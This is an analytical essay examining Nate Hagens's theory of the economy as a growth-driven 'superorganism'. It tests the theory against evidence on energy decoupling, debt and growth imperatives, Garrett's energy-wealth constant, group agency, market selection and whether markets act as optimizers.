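In *Why the World Feels Like It's Falling Apart*, a short talk from 2025, Hagens describes the superorganism more loosely than in his 2020 paper, as arising partly from billions of people working towards the same goal. In the paper, people pursue separate goals, and the overall direction is a side effect. The difference matters for anyone who wants to change the system, because persuading people to give up a shared goal of growth would achieve little if they never had one.

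Hagens thinks change is possible. According to the highlights printed with a 2020 reprint of his paper, the superorganism "doesn't need to be the destiny" of the human species. He argues that human biology will stay the same, but culture and the economic system could change. He proposes taxes on non-renewable resources, a smaller role for speculative finance, and upper and lower limits on income. He has little interest in asking people to reduce their own consumption, because each person is one eight-billionth of the whole and consuming less would only make that share smaller.

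But Hagens predicts that leaders will not prepare for the end of growth before it happens, and that borrowing will keep the economy expanding until credit reaches its limits and energy becomes more expensive. He expects a forced contraction to follow, which he calls the Great Simplification. It would leave people with less energy, fewer goods and more local economies. He avoids the word "collapse" because it sounds final and all-or-nothing. He points out that a 30% fall in US output would return output per person only to its 1990s level, and a 50% fall to its 1973 level. Those comparisons are a little too comforting, because Americans in 1973 had debts, pensions and jobs suited to an economy of that size, and a country that shrank back to it would still have the obligations of a larger one. Hagens acknowledges the danger when he warns of a likely global depression.

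### Are people like ants?

The biological side of the theory draws heavily on the work of two American economists, John Gowdy and Lisi Krall. When Gowdy appeared on Hagens's podcast, Hagens (2022) acknowledged an intellectual debt going back 20 years, which included the idea of the superorganism. Gowdy and Krall study ultrasociality, a form of social life, rare in nature, with a full-time division of labour in which some members gather no food and others feed them. In an interview with Evonomics, Krall described leafcutter ants, which farm and live in vast colonies. Their division of labour goes so far that their bodies differ by job.

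Gowdy and Krall argue that farming made human societies ultrasocial too. They explain the change partly by group selection, which is natural selection acting on whole groups as well as on individuals. On this view, a farming society could grow and displace its neighbours even if many of its members lived worse than hunter-gatherers. That would explain how people came to serve an economic system that doesn't meet their needs very well.

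Several scholars disputed this when the two economists set out their theory in a journal. Sheskin, Lambert and Baumard (2016) argued that large societies spread because they are better places to find people to cooperate with. Individuals in them could have more surviving children, so the explanation doesn't need selection between groups. Stith and Vigil (2016) also preferred to explain economic behaviour by individuals' strategies. If they are right, people joined large societies because they benefited, and the idea of a higher power that overrides its members may be unnecessary.

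Hagens can concede most of this, because his three rules are about individuals and a murmuration forms without any competition between flocks. Sheskin and colleagues also help his case by observing that many of the costs Gowdy and Krall describe, such as patriarchy, lower people's quality of life without lowering their biological fitness. Individual selection alone can therefore produce a misaligned optimizer, in the form of a way of life that spreads because it produces more children, even though it makes many of the people who live it miserable.

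The comparison with ants is harder to defend. Most worker ants leave no offspring and pass on their genes by helping relatives, so they largely share in the colony's success. People have their own children and compete with one another for jobs and mates. Even Francis Heylighen, who thinks of society as an organism with communication networks for nerves, calls it an "ambivalent system" because individuals are still partly selfish. Ant colonies have internal conflicts too, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one. Noles and Danovitch (2016) suggest that humans became ultrasocial by a different route, dividing up knowledge, which didn't require the radical evolutionary changes seen in other species. A nurse can retrain as a teacher, but a leafcutter ant can't switch jobs this way because its body is suited to one kind of work.

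There is also only one world economy. Animals acquired their survival instincts because those without them left fewer descendants, but the world economy has no rivals and no offspring. Hagens partly answers this by saying that today's system outcompeted other kinds of economy as it became global. Competition between firms and between states could also have favoured those that sought growth. But that would make the economy he describes more like a forest than a healthy body, whose parts don't compete in this way. Each tree grows tall because its neighbours would otherwise take the light. The whole forest becomes very tall, but no tree gets more sun than it would if they had all stayed short.

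Hagens says the world economy's energy use rises with its output in the same way that an animal's energy use rises with its mass. Under Kleiber's law, an animal's energy use is proportional to its mass to the power of three-quarters, so an animal twice as heavy needs only about 68% more energy. If the economy does follow this pattern, that is evidence about how large networks distribute fuel and goods. It doesn't show that the economy is an organism, since by his account roads and petrol stations follow similar rules.

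In *Disengaging from the ultrasocial economy*, Gowdy and Krall (2016) stood by their definition of ultrasociality and by group selection. They accepted that earlier societies had simpler forms of the division of labour, but maintained that ultrasociality began with farming. They also asked how far an entire culture can change its own destiny. Unlike ants, people can discuss their society's future. But in *The ultrasocial origin of our existential crisis*, the first chapter of a 2021 book, Gowdy observes that people have mostly failed to deal with climate change and inequality, even though they understand both problems and have devised workable solutions. He traces the failure to humanity's evolutionary history.

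Another objection is that this is simply capitalism, and that a story about ants and evolution excuses the people who profit from it. An article published by Resilience answers that capitalism is only one form of a change that began with agriculture, and notes that the human population grew from about six million to at least 100 million in the 8,000 years after farming started. But that is average growth of only about 0.035% a year, which doubles a population every 2,000 years. The modern economy doubles in about 24 years at the 3% annual growth Hagens assumes. Farming may explain why societies began to pursue a surplus, but it can't explain this acceleration. Hagens needs fossil fuels and credit to explain that, and a critic of capitalism can reply that they would not have been used on this scale without capitalism.

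## Does economic growth need ever more energy, and must the economy grow?

Hagens relies on two claims to explain why growth sped up after 1800 and why it continues. The first is that output cannot keep rising without more energy, and the second is that an economy built on debt has no safe way to stop growing. The world could grow richer on less fuel if the first claim is wrong, and people could settle for a steady economy without wrecking it if the second is wrong.

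### What a 99.4% correlation shows

Hagens reports a 99.4% correlation between world energy use and world output from 1965 to 2012, and he takes this as proof of a tight link. A correlation of 100% means that the two series form a straight line when plotted against each other. But any two series that rise steadily will come close to that, even if one rises much faster. If output had grown by 3% a year over those 47 years and energy use by only 1%, output would have quadrupled while energy use rose by 60%. The energy used per dollar of output would have fallen by 60%, but the correlation would still be about 99.3%.

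His own figures show the link loosening. The world used 11 megajoules of energy per dollar of output in 1965 and 8 in 2012, a fall of 27%. This ratio is called energy intensity, and it is a much better guide than the correlation, because energy use is simply output multiplied by intensity. For small changes, that gives:

growth in energy use ≈ growth in output − rate at which intensity falls

World output grew by 3.1% in 2025 and energy demand by 1.3%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, therefore fell by nearly 2%. It would have had to fall by about 3% for energy use to stay flat.

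The longer record falls well short of that. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), over 75 years energy demand grew six-fold and the world economy grew 14-fold, so energy use per unit of output fell by about 1.1% a year.

| Period | Fall in world energy intensity, per year | Data from |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–2025 | 1.1% | Energy Institute |
| 1965–2012 | 0.7% | Hagens |
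| 2010–2019 | about 2% | IEA |
| 2019–2024 | 1.3% | IEA |
| 2025 | nearly 2% | IEA |

These rates come from different measures of energy and output, so they can be compared only roughly. For example, the Energy Institute put energy growth in 2025 at 1.7%, while the IEA put it at 1.3%. But all the rates show relative decoupling, meaning that output has grown faster than energy use. Hagens calls this decoupling "negligible", which is hard to accept over the long run, because today's economy would need more than twice the energy it uses if it still needed as much per unit of output as in 1950.

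He is right that the world has not achieved absolute decoupling, in which output grows while energy use falls. World energy supply reached a record of more than 600 exajoules (EJ) in 2025, and every source of energy contributed to the increase. (An exajoule is a billion billion joules.) Material use fits his account even better. By his figures, the world extracted 3.2 times as much fuel, ore, biomass and other raw material in 2010 as in 1970, while the economy grew 3.4-fold.

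### Primary energy and useful work

Most of these figures measure primary energy, which includes all the heat from the coal a power station burns, even though much of it is lost. Carbon Brief, in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* (2026), warns that this measure inflates the importance of fossil fuels. The think tank Ember, a partner in the Energy Institute's review, estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat, and that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. A country that replaced its coal plants with solar panels and its petrol cars with electric ones could therefore use much less primary energy even if its people drove just as far.

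This makes absolute decoupling of primary energy more likely in future than the past 75 years suggest. It also suggests a better argument for Hagens' side, which is that an economy may need a fixed amount of useful work, such as motion and heat at the right temperature, rather than a fixed amount of coal and oil. *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use and GHG emissions* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer, Virág and colleagues, 2020), the largest review of the subject, gives this some support. Across 835 peer-reviewed articles, it found frequent relative decoupling for materials and carbon emissions, but not for useful exergy, which is the part of the energy that does work once engines, furnaces and lamps have converted it. Primary energy had decoupled from output largely to the extent that this conversion became more efficient.

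Physics limits how much energy efficiency can save. An engine can't turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into motion, so if economic output rises in step with useful work, the savings will eventually run out. But that limit is far off if two-thirds of the energy supply is still wasted, and nobody has shown that output must always rise in step with useful work.

### Carbon is a different question

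Energy use can rise while emissions fall, if the new energy is clean enough and some of it replaces fossil fuel. In 2025, China's energy demand rose by 1.7% while its carbon emissions fell by about 0.5%, according to the IEA. Worldwide, emissions rose more slowly than energy demand, by 0.4%, but still reached a record high.

More than 20 countries, including the United States and Britain, have cut their emissions while their economies grew. Hagens dismisses this because those countries moved much of their heavy industry to places such as China and now import the goods. The objection is fair, since national statistics normally count emissions where goods are made. Researchers can correct for this by counting emissions where the goods are used, so that the carbon from Chinese steel in a British building counts as Britain's.

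Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, applied this consumption-based method to 36 high-income countries. They found that 11 had achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019, so offshoring can't explain all of the progress. To test whether this progress was fast enough, they gave each country a share, in proportion to its population, of the carbon the world could still emit while meeting the goals of the Paris climate agreement. At the rates they had achieved, the 11 countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%, and would emit 27 times their fair share for 1.5°C of warming in the process. The University of Leeds, where Vogel worked, announced the result as proof that green growth is not happening.

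That conclusion depends heavily on the standard used. An equal share for every person is a demanding test for rich countries, and a country can fail it and still be cutting emissions as it grows. The study is strong evidence that decoupling has been far too slow, but weaker evidence that it can't speed up. Haberl and colleagues similarly concluded from the wider literature that decoupling at the rates observed so far won't produce large, rapid cuts by itself.

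Hagens's argument in his 2020 paper that renewables were adding to fossil fuels rather than replacing them still fits energy as a whole, but it no longer fits electricity. He noted that the rise in electricity demand in 2018 alone was greater than all the solar power ever installed. In 2025, by the IEA's count, electricity demand rose by about 800 terawatt-hours and solar output by 600. Renewables and nuclear together grew by more than demand did, so fossil fuel generation fell slightly. Across all energy uses, the world still burned more coal, oil and gas than the year before.

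### Garrett's constant

Hagens also cites a much bolder claim about energy, from the atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett. Garrett agrees that the world uses less and less energy per dollar of yearly output. But he argues that energy use has a fixed ratio to something else, which he calls wealth. In *Can we predict long-run economic growth?* (2012), Garrett defines wealth as all past production added together, after adjusting for inflation. If *Y* is the world's output in a year, *W* the sum of all output up to now and *E* the current rate of energy use, then

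*E* = λ*W*, where *W* = ∫*Y* d*t*

and λ is a constant. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020), in *Past production constrains current energy demands*, put λ at 5.9 gigawatts per trillion dollars (at 2010 prices), with a standard deviation of only about 2% between 1980 and 2017. They explain it by comparing civilisation to a growing child. The child turns a little of each day's food into new flesh, and the larger body then needs more food every day just to keep going. In the same way, the roads and cities that people built long ago still need energy now.

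If this were a law of nature, every trillion dollars of output would permanently add 5.9 gigawatts to the world's energy needs, even if yearly output stopped growing. Efficiency gains would make energy needs grow faster, because more output from the same energy would add to *W* faster.

Early critics replied that the ratio of energy to output was falling. In *GDP is not Wealth*, Garrett (2014) correctly answered that they had tested the wrong ratio. The real weakness is the definition of wealth, because *W* can only go up. A restaurant meal from 1980 counts as part of today's wealth, and so does a factory that closed decades ago. If the world economy shrank every year until almost nothing was left, *W* would still be rising even though energy use had fallen nearly to zero. Garrett and colleagues raise the meal example themselves and concede that wealth can't simply be a sum of production,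 but they argue that the sum still works as a measure if a steady share of output goes into things that last.

The definition also makes a constant ratio easy to find. Because *W* is a huge running total, each year's output adds only about 2% to it, whether the year is good or bad. Energy use also grew by about 2% a year between 1980 and 2010. Two quantities that grow at the same rate keep the same ratio whether or not one causes the other, so those three decades hardly tested the theory. The years that followed were a better test. From 2010 to 2017, *W* grew by 2.33% a year and energy use by 1.60%, which lowered the ratio by about 5%. Garrett and colleagues suggest that data errors may be responsible, but say that a sustained fall would be a sign of decoupling. Energy demand grew by 2% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025, still slower than *W*.

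Brian Hanley admires the theory and tried to repair it. His *Toward better understanding of energy in economics* (2025) extended the data back to 14,000 BC and found that the ratio varied greatly before 1970 and has drifted since. He also argues that the ratio could never be constant, because it averages over more than 359 million firms whose machinery differs and changes. That doesn't follow, since an average can be stable while its parts change, and his data are better evidence than this argument. During the public review of Hanley's *Critique of 'Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history'* (2025), Andrew Jarvis objected that Garrett's sum has "perfect memory", and Garrett replied that the inflation adjustment already allows for decay. Another reviewer, Blair Fix, doubted that anyone can measure world output well enough to test such a theory, especially for centuries when most people rarely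 used money.

Even a true constant could not show that the economy cannot stop growing. Taken literally, the equation implies that if energy use stopped rising, output would have to be zero, because any output at all would add to *W*. In *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history*, Garrett and colleagues (2022) accept this and suggest that inflation would wipe out the real value of whatever people produced. Their 2020 paper more sensibly allows for a steady economy in which all production goes into consumption and upkeep. But *W* would keep rising in that economy while energy use stayed flat, so the ratio would no longer be constant.

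### Thirty years against ten thousand

Hagens opens his paper by claiming that if the world economy keeps growing at about 3% a year, people will use as much energy and materials in the next 30 years or so as in the past 10,000. Historical figures allow a rough check of the energy claim. Hanley's figures put world energy use at about 20 EJ in 1800. The Energy Institute reports a six-fold increase since 1950, to 600 EJ, which implies about 100 EJ in 1950. Assuming smooth growth between those dates, the world has used about 28,000 EJ since 1800.

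If energy use grew by 3% a year from 2025, people would use about 29,000 EJ over the next 30 years, roughly as much as they have used since 1800. But people also used energy in the 9,800 years before that, mostly as food, firewood and fodder. If they used an average of 2 EJ a year, a tenth of the level in 1800, that would add almost 20,000 EJ to the total. It would then take about 41 years of 3% growth, rather than 30, to match the energy used in the past 10,000 years.

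The claim also assumes that energy use grows as fast as output, which it hasn't done for decades. If energy use kept growing at its 2025 rate of 1.3% a year, reaching the same total would take about 55 years. The claim is exaggerated, but people now in their twenties could still live to see the world use more energy during their adult lives than it had used in all the time since farming began.

### Does debt force the economy to grow?

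A growth imperative is a mechanism that penalises an economy or a firm for not growing, whatever its members want. Hagens attributes much of this imperative to debt. Banks create new money when they make a loan, but not the money needed to pay the interest. Borrowers as a group therefore seem to owe more money than exists, and can pay only if somebody takes out another loan. On this argument, debt must keep growing, and the economy must grow to support it.

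The argument confuses an amount of money with the payments that people make with it. Imagine a town whose only bank created all the money there by lending 1,000 at 5% interest. The borrowers, who run the town's shops, pay 50 a year in interest, and the bank spends it on wages for its staff and dividends for its owners. The staff and owners spend that income in the shops, and the shopkeepers use the same 50 to pay the next year's interest. When a shopkeeper pays off a loan, the bank lends the same amount to someone else. The town can carry on like this indefinitely, with positive interest, constant debt and no growth.

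If the bank hoards the interest, 50 disappears from circulation every year, and after 20 years the town has no money left unless the bank lends more. The economist Mathias Binswanger argued in 2009 that this creates a growth imperative, because banks have to keep part of their profits as a reserve against losses. But a bank needs a larger reserve mainly when it is making more loans. In an economy with constant debt, it could pay out most of what it earns.

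Tim Jackson and Peter Victor's 2015 paper *Does credit create a 'growth imperative'?* tested the idea with a simulation that tracks every payment in an economy, so that one group's spending is always another's income and every debt is somebody's asset. The simulated economy could settle into a state with almost no growth even though people borrowed and paid interest. Other models of this kind give the same result if savers eventually spend what they earn. If lenders reinvest all their interest, the debts owed to them grow without limit, and a stagnant economy will eventually be unable to pay.

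These models show that the accounts of a steady economy can balance, but not that the present economy could get there without a crisis. Hagens has a stronger case about the risks of that transition. He puts the world's debts at more than 300% of its yearly output. If output grows by 5% in money terms, a ratio of 300% falls to 286% within a year, even if nobody repays anything. If growth stops, this relief disappears, and people who borrowed expecting their incomes to rise may default. The danger comes from stopping suddenly after a long boom in lending. A slower stop would reduce it, and so would inflation, because debts are fixed in money terms and rising prices shrink them relative to output, just as growth does.

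### Competition, jobs and pensions

Oliver Richters and Andreas Siemoneit reviewed the other candidates in *Growth imperatives* (2019) and judged technology the most important. Suppose a bakery's rivals buy faster ovens. The bakery has to invest in one too, or they will undercut its prices. But the town doesn't have to eat more bread, and if bread sales stay the same, it needs fewer bakers.

The pressure on firms reaches the whole economy through unemployment. If each hour of work produces 2% more every year and total output stays flat, the economy needs 18% fewer hours after ten years. A government can try to create new jobs through growth, which is the usual choice, or it can share the remaining work by cutting a 40-hour week to about 33 hours. Weekly pay could stay the same because each hour would produce 22% more, so workers would get an extra day off each week instead of a pay rise.

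Few firms or workers could make that bargain alone. A firm that cut its hours while its rivals didn't would have to hire and train more people, and many workers want the pay rise, partly because their neighbours are getting one. The bargain would probably require a law or a national agreement. Richters and Siemoneit would go further and limit the use of natural resources, because cheap resources make it so profitable to replace people with machines.

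Pensions add to the pressure for growth. Hagens writes that pension funds count on returns of 7–8% a year, which a stagnant economy would be unlikely to provide. The funds would have to pay out less or collect more from workers. If the number of pensioners were also rising, each worker would have to give up a larger share of the flat output. That would cause bitter political arguments over how to divide what the economy produces, but it would still produce enough to feed the pensioners.

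Together, these pressures explain why almost every government pursues growth. But they come from contracts, working hours and pension rules, which governments can change, so they don't fit the "survival instincts" that Hagens attributes to the superorganism well. They may still feel much like survival instincts to a finance minister facing an election.

Japan is the closest thing to a real test of an economy without growth. Measured in yen, its output was lower in 2012 than in 1997, and interest rates were close to zero for most of that time. The financial system survived, and unemployment peaked at about 5.5%. But the government ran up debts of more than twice the country's yearly output, partly because it borrowed and spent what firms and households would not. Many people who left school or university in the worst years spent much of their working lives in insecure jobs. The test is also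 imperfect, because much of the fall in yen came from lower prices, while the volume of goods and services kept growing slowly. And Japan could sell its cars and machines to countries that were still growing, which would not be possible if the whole world stopped growing at once.

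## Can a company or a market have a goal of its own?

Competition and debt can push a company to grow even if nobody in it wants growth. But a company is literally an optimizer only if it has an objective, and a sceptic will say that the objective always belongs to somebody, such as the founder, the managers or the shareholders. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit think instead that some organisations are group agents, which form judgements and act on them consistently enough to count as agents in their own right. They base part of their argument on what happens when a board votes.

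### Three directors and a factory

Suppose three directors have to decide whether to build a factory. They all agree that the company should build it if and only if demand for the product will last and the work can be finished on budget. They vote as follows.

| | Will demand last? | Can it be finished on budget? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
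| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, the board holds by majority vote that both conditions are met and still refuses to build. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It need not be rare. If each director were equally likely to answer yes or no to each of the first two questions, it would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9% of the time.

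The problem also arises when a single reason is enough to justify a decision. In Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. A majority rejects each ground, yet two of the three judges vote for a retrial.

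A company that contradicted itself like this could hardly explain its plans to a bank, so it needs a procedure for keeping its decisions consistent. The board could vote only on the two conditions and let the decision follow, which means building the factory although two of the three directors oppose it. Or it could vote only on whether to build, and reject the factory. Two companies whose directors hold the same opinions could therefore make opposite decisions.

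When a decision depends on three conditions, a company can even reach a conclusion that none of its members holds. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells an example of Pettit's in which three employees consider giving up some of their pay. Each condition for the sacrifice has majority support, but each employee thinks a different one fails, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If the firm followed the majority on each condition, it would approve the sacrifice anyway. Three people would probably notice this and talk it over, but a large company might not, because its sales department forecasts demand, its engineers estimate costs, and a rule about expected returns turns their figures into a decision.

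According to List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an agent must have some representation of how things are, some goal for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. A company can meet these conditions with its accounts, targets and staff. A crowd of pedestrians can't, and List thinks that workers on strike don't become a group agent just by acting together. He describes group agents as a special case of AI that runs on social "hardware" instead of electronics. If he is right, Stross's phrase "slow AI" is nearly literal, although List's conditions don't require a company to be especially clever.

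List believes in group agents mainly because social scientists need them to explain behaviour. If we can't explain what something does without treating it as an agent, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think it is one. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as rational and self-interested, and List suggests that a profit-maximizing firm may fit that description better than any human being. Philosophers still disagree about this. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals come to coordinate their intentions, and asks in her subtitle whether groups really exist. List's argument is also stronger for some companies than for others. Krugman's bankers enriched themselves while their firms went under, which is easier to explain by looking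 at the individual bankers than by treating each firm as an agent.

Even if List and Pettit are right, their theory doesn't imply that a company has any particular goal, so the claim that companies pursue profit needs a separate argument. List's examples of group agents also include churches, universities and charities. And a goal that seems to be the company's may partly be the chair's, since a chair who wanted the factory would ask the board to vote on the two conditions and skip the last question.

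### Selection for profit

A market can favor profitable firms even if nobody in it wants profit, as the economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He began by denying that anyone can follow the instruction "maximize profit" when the future is uncertain, because every plan has a range of possible results. One plan may have a higher average profit than another but also a higher risk of a large loss, and there is no fact about which of the two maximizes profit. But firms that make a profit still survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

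Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows this can predict where the traffic will be after a few hours, though no traveller planned anything. If the petrol stations are moved to another road, the traffic will move too, without any traveller changing course. The travellers still driving were lucky, though observers may call them far-sighted.

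In the same way, a town's restaurants could become better at making money over the years because the worst ones close, even if no owner ever learned anything. The optimizer in that case is the whole changing population of restaurants, whereas List's claim is about single firms. An industry may drift towards profit even if none of its companies is trying to maximize it, and a company may be an agent that doesn't pursue profit.

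Selection of this kind is often weak. Alchian stresses that firms need "realized positive profits, not maximum profits", and compares them to runners in a race, where the fastest wins even if everyone loafs. Long survival doesn't prove much either. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is level with the other again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A century-old company might have survived by the same kind of luck, and to tell, one would have to know how many companies started out with it.

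### What managers do when they are safe

A firm that only has to beat its rivals can spend some of what it earns on other things, but the threat of a takeover limits how much. The blog post *Maximum Maximization* gives the example of a monopoly that earns $50 million a year but could earn $100 million. At an interest rate of 5%, the company is worth $1 billion now and would be worth $2 billion if it were run to maximize profit. A raider could buy 50.1% of the shares for $501 million, replace the chief executive, and own a stake worth $1.002 billion. In practice, shareholders who guessed the plan would hold out for a higher price. The threat disappears if the company isn't publicly traded or the law lets its managers block the sale.

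Many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which let economists see what managers do when they feel safer. *Enjoying the quiet life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) found that wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. Companies closed fewer old plants and built fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. If managers or their companies had an appetite for growth, one would expect the managers to have used their freedom to expand, but they didn't. They seem to have preferred fewer arguments and less upheaval.

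Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that this depended on competition. After the laws passed, firms in industries with little competition performed significantly worse, and their wages and overheads rose. Firms in competitive industries showed no significant change, as we would expect from Alchian's argument. The laws are an imperfect experiment because many companies already had other defences against takeovers, so the laws may not have made them much safer. Still, the two studies together suggest that profit-seeking comes largely from outside pressure and weakens when that pressure does.

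According to Elhauge (2018), American law gives managers some discretion to sacrifice profits, partly because courts can't tell a donation that will pay for itself in goodwill from one that won't. This discretion has limits, which become much tighter when managers are in their last period in charge and market pressure therefore stops working. Many people believe instead that the law requires companies to maximize profit. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on catastrophic risks, describes public corporations as having this legal duty in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a recorded conversation with Hagens.

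"Profit maximizer" describes a company in a crowded industry reasonably well, but it poorly describes a secure monopoly or a firm whose founder controls the votes. I would call most large companies optimizers, but their objective is often a mixture of profit and whatever else the people in charge want and nobody stops them from pursuing.

### What a perfect market maximizes

A market has no board and no votes, so List's three conditions don't help here. Economists can say exactly what a market optimizes, but only under ideal conditions: nobody is big enough to influence prices, everything people care about has a price, people affect each other only through trade, and each extra unit of something is worth a little less than the one before. In 1960 Takashi Negishi proved that under these conditions a market in equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utility, meaning how well each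 person's wants are satisfied. Each person's weight is one divided by the extra utility they would get from one more unit of wealth. An extra dollar usually means less to a rich person, so the rich get more weight.

Imagine an economy with 100 hours of labour, where each hour can produce either a bottle of wine or a loaf of bread. Anna wants only wine and has enough wealth to buy 90 hours. Ben wants only bread and can buy 10. Their utility is logarithmic, so doubling what either of them consumes always adds the same amount. One more bottle is worth about 1/90 to Anna and one more loaf about 1/10 to Ben, which makes their weights 90 and 10. If *w* is the amount of wine and *b* the amount of bread, the market maximizes

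90 ln *w* + 10 ln *b*, where *w* + *b* = 100

The sum is highest when moving a little labour from one product to the other would make no difference, which happens when 90/*w* = 10/*b*. The solution is 90 bottles and 10 loaves, exactly what Anna and Ben can afford. With equal weights, it would be 50 of each. An extra hour of work would do Ben nine times as much good as Anna, but her utility counts nine times as much as his, so the market has no reason to move it. (This assumes that one can compare two people's utility at all, which many economists doubt.)

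This objective is peculiar because nobody chose the weights, and economists have to work them out from the result. If Anna gave Ben 40 of her 90, both weights would become 50 and the same market would maximize a different sum. Under these conditions, suitable weights exist for practically any outcome in which nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Negishi's result therefore means that a perfect market wastes nothing and gives people weight in proportion to their means. That is useful to know, but a market's objective changes whenever somebody inherits wealth, so it is not much like a paperclip maximizer, which has a fixed goal.

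Growth isn't part of the objective either. If Anna and Ben both came to prefer a shorter working day, a perfect market would give them one, and output would fall.

The result does not hold when there are externalities. In the earlier factory example, cutting output from ten units to four would cost the owner 18 and save the people downstream 36. If they paid the owner 27 to do it, each side would be better off by 9. That would raise any weighted sum of their utilities that gives both sides positive weight, so the market outcome wasn't maximizing any such sum. Even in theory, a market with large externalities is not optimizing on behalf of the people in it.

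### Why an economy isn't one big shopper

In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that an economy need not behave like one rational chooser, even if everyone in it chooses rationally.

The town's farmers own 300 sacks of wheat and its weavers own 300 bolts of cloth. Farmers want two sacks of wheat to go with every bolt of cloth, and weavers want two bolts of cloth to go with every sack of wheat. Neither group has any use for wheat or cloth beyond those proportions. The table shows what they would try to buy at two different prices.

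| Price of a sack, in bolts | Wheat for farmers | Wheat for weavers | Total wheat | Total cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 240 | 75 | 315 | 270 |

When the price of wheat doubles, the town wants more of it. At the lower price, everything in the town is worth 600 bolts, and the town chose the first basket even though it could have afforded the second row's basket, which would have cost 585. At the higher price, everything in the town is worth 900 bolts, exactly enough to afford the first basket, but the town now chooses the second. A single shopper with settled tastes wouldn't switch like this. The town does, though nobody's tastes have changed, because the higher price makes the farmers richer and they like wheat.

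Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that even when every person is rational, the total demand of enough different people can respond to prices in almost any way. The main restrictions are that it depends only on relative prices, changes without sudden jumps, and adds up to what people can afford. The theorem doesn't establish how often real economies behave so oddly, but it does show that an economy need not have consistent goals just because its members do.

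At a price of 1, the town's buyers want exactly the 300 sacks that exist. If something pushes the price up to 2, they want 315, and the shortage will tend to push the price higher still. The market doesn't correct the disturbance, so it isn't an optimizer at a price of 1 by Flint's definition.

The economist Friedrich Hayek, a prominent defender of markets, didn't think a market had goals. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he reserved the word "economy" for an organization, such as a household or a firm, that arranges its resources to serve a ranked list of ends. A market is a network of many such economies and has no list of its own. Hayek considered this its great merit, because people who would never agree on what matters most can still trade with one another. In 1945 he had explained how this works with the example of tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price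 rises, and people all over the world use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

I think Hayek was right that a market has no purpose, at least in his sense of a ranked list of ends. But if a market returns to its course after a disturbance, it could still be an optimizer by Flint's definition, as a tree is.

### Two recessions

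The world economy has had two large shocks this century. Output fell by a little over 1% in 2009 and grew by more than 4% the year after. It fell by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021. Energy use, which Hagens cares about more, fell slightly in 2009 and by more than 4% in 2020, and both times passed its old level within two years.

An economy can resume growing after a shock without making up for what it lost, just as a pile of rubbish at a landfill starts growing again after someone takes away a lorryload. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint says a satellite isn't an optimizing system because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. To pass a stricter version of the test, an economy would have to grow unusually fast until it was back on the path it would have followed without the shock.

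The United States returned to its earlier growth path after one recession but not the other. Its output passed the 2007 peak by 2011, but ten years after the crisis it was still roughly a tenth below its pre-crisis path, which is closer to the satellite. After the 2020 recession, output returned within about three years to the path forecasters had drawn before the pandemic, which is closer to the ball in the valley. Many poorer countries did not catch up so quickly.

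It is also hard to say what "on course" means for something meant to grow forever. Flint notices this problem with a person trying to make money, whose target is only a direction, with no upper bound. An economy will nearly always count as on course if the target is looser, and will often fail to if it is stricter.

Central banks and governments intervened on an enormous scale in both episodes, so neither shows whether markets would have recovered by themselves. In the 1930s, when governments were slower to act, American output took about seven years to return to its 1929 level. Flint would count the government as part of the system, like the robot that carries the ball over a barrier, and on that view the economy and the state together are a fairly strong optimizer.

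But a robot makes a system easier to redirect. Flint points out that a tiny change to the robot's code could send the ball somewhere else, whereas nobody can change where gravity pulls it, and changing a tree's target would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once. Governments showed in 2020 that they can be redirected too. They closed shops, offices and borders to save lives, knowing that output would collapse. China, which sets a target for economic growth almost every year, didn't set one that year. If the world economy has a drive to grow that overrides the people in it, they were still able to override that drive for several months.

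### Is growth the goal or a by-product?

In their 2023 conversation, Hagens told Schmachtenberger that he had thought of the superorganism, the growth compulsion of the global market, as the underlying cause of the world's worst risks. Schmachtenberger countered that "narrow goal-achieving is the underlying generative dynamic" and that growth is an "epiphenomenon", a second-order effect. People, firms and states pursue their own goals, along with the money and power that would help with almost any goal, but nobody is pursuing the growth of the whole system.

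In Schmachtenberger and Hagens's discussion, growth comes from rivalry. A surplus makes me more secure but my rival relatively less secure, so he builds one too, and then I need a bigger one. Suppose two firms each have reserves of 100, and each wants 10% more than the other. The first goes to 110, the second to 121 and the first to about 133. Their combined reserves have risen from 200 to about 254 in three moves. Neither firm has any interest in the total, but they keep adding to it because they can never both be satisfied.

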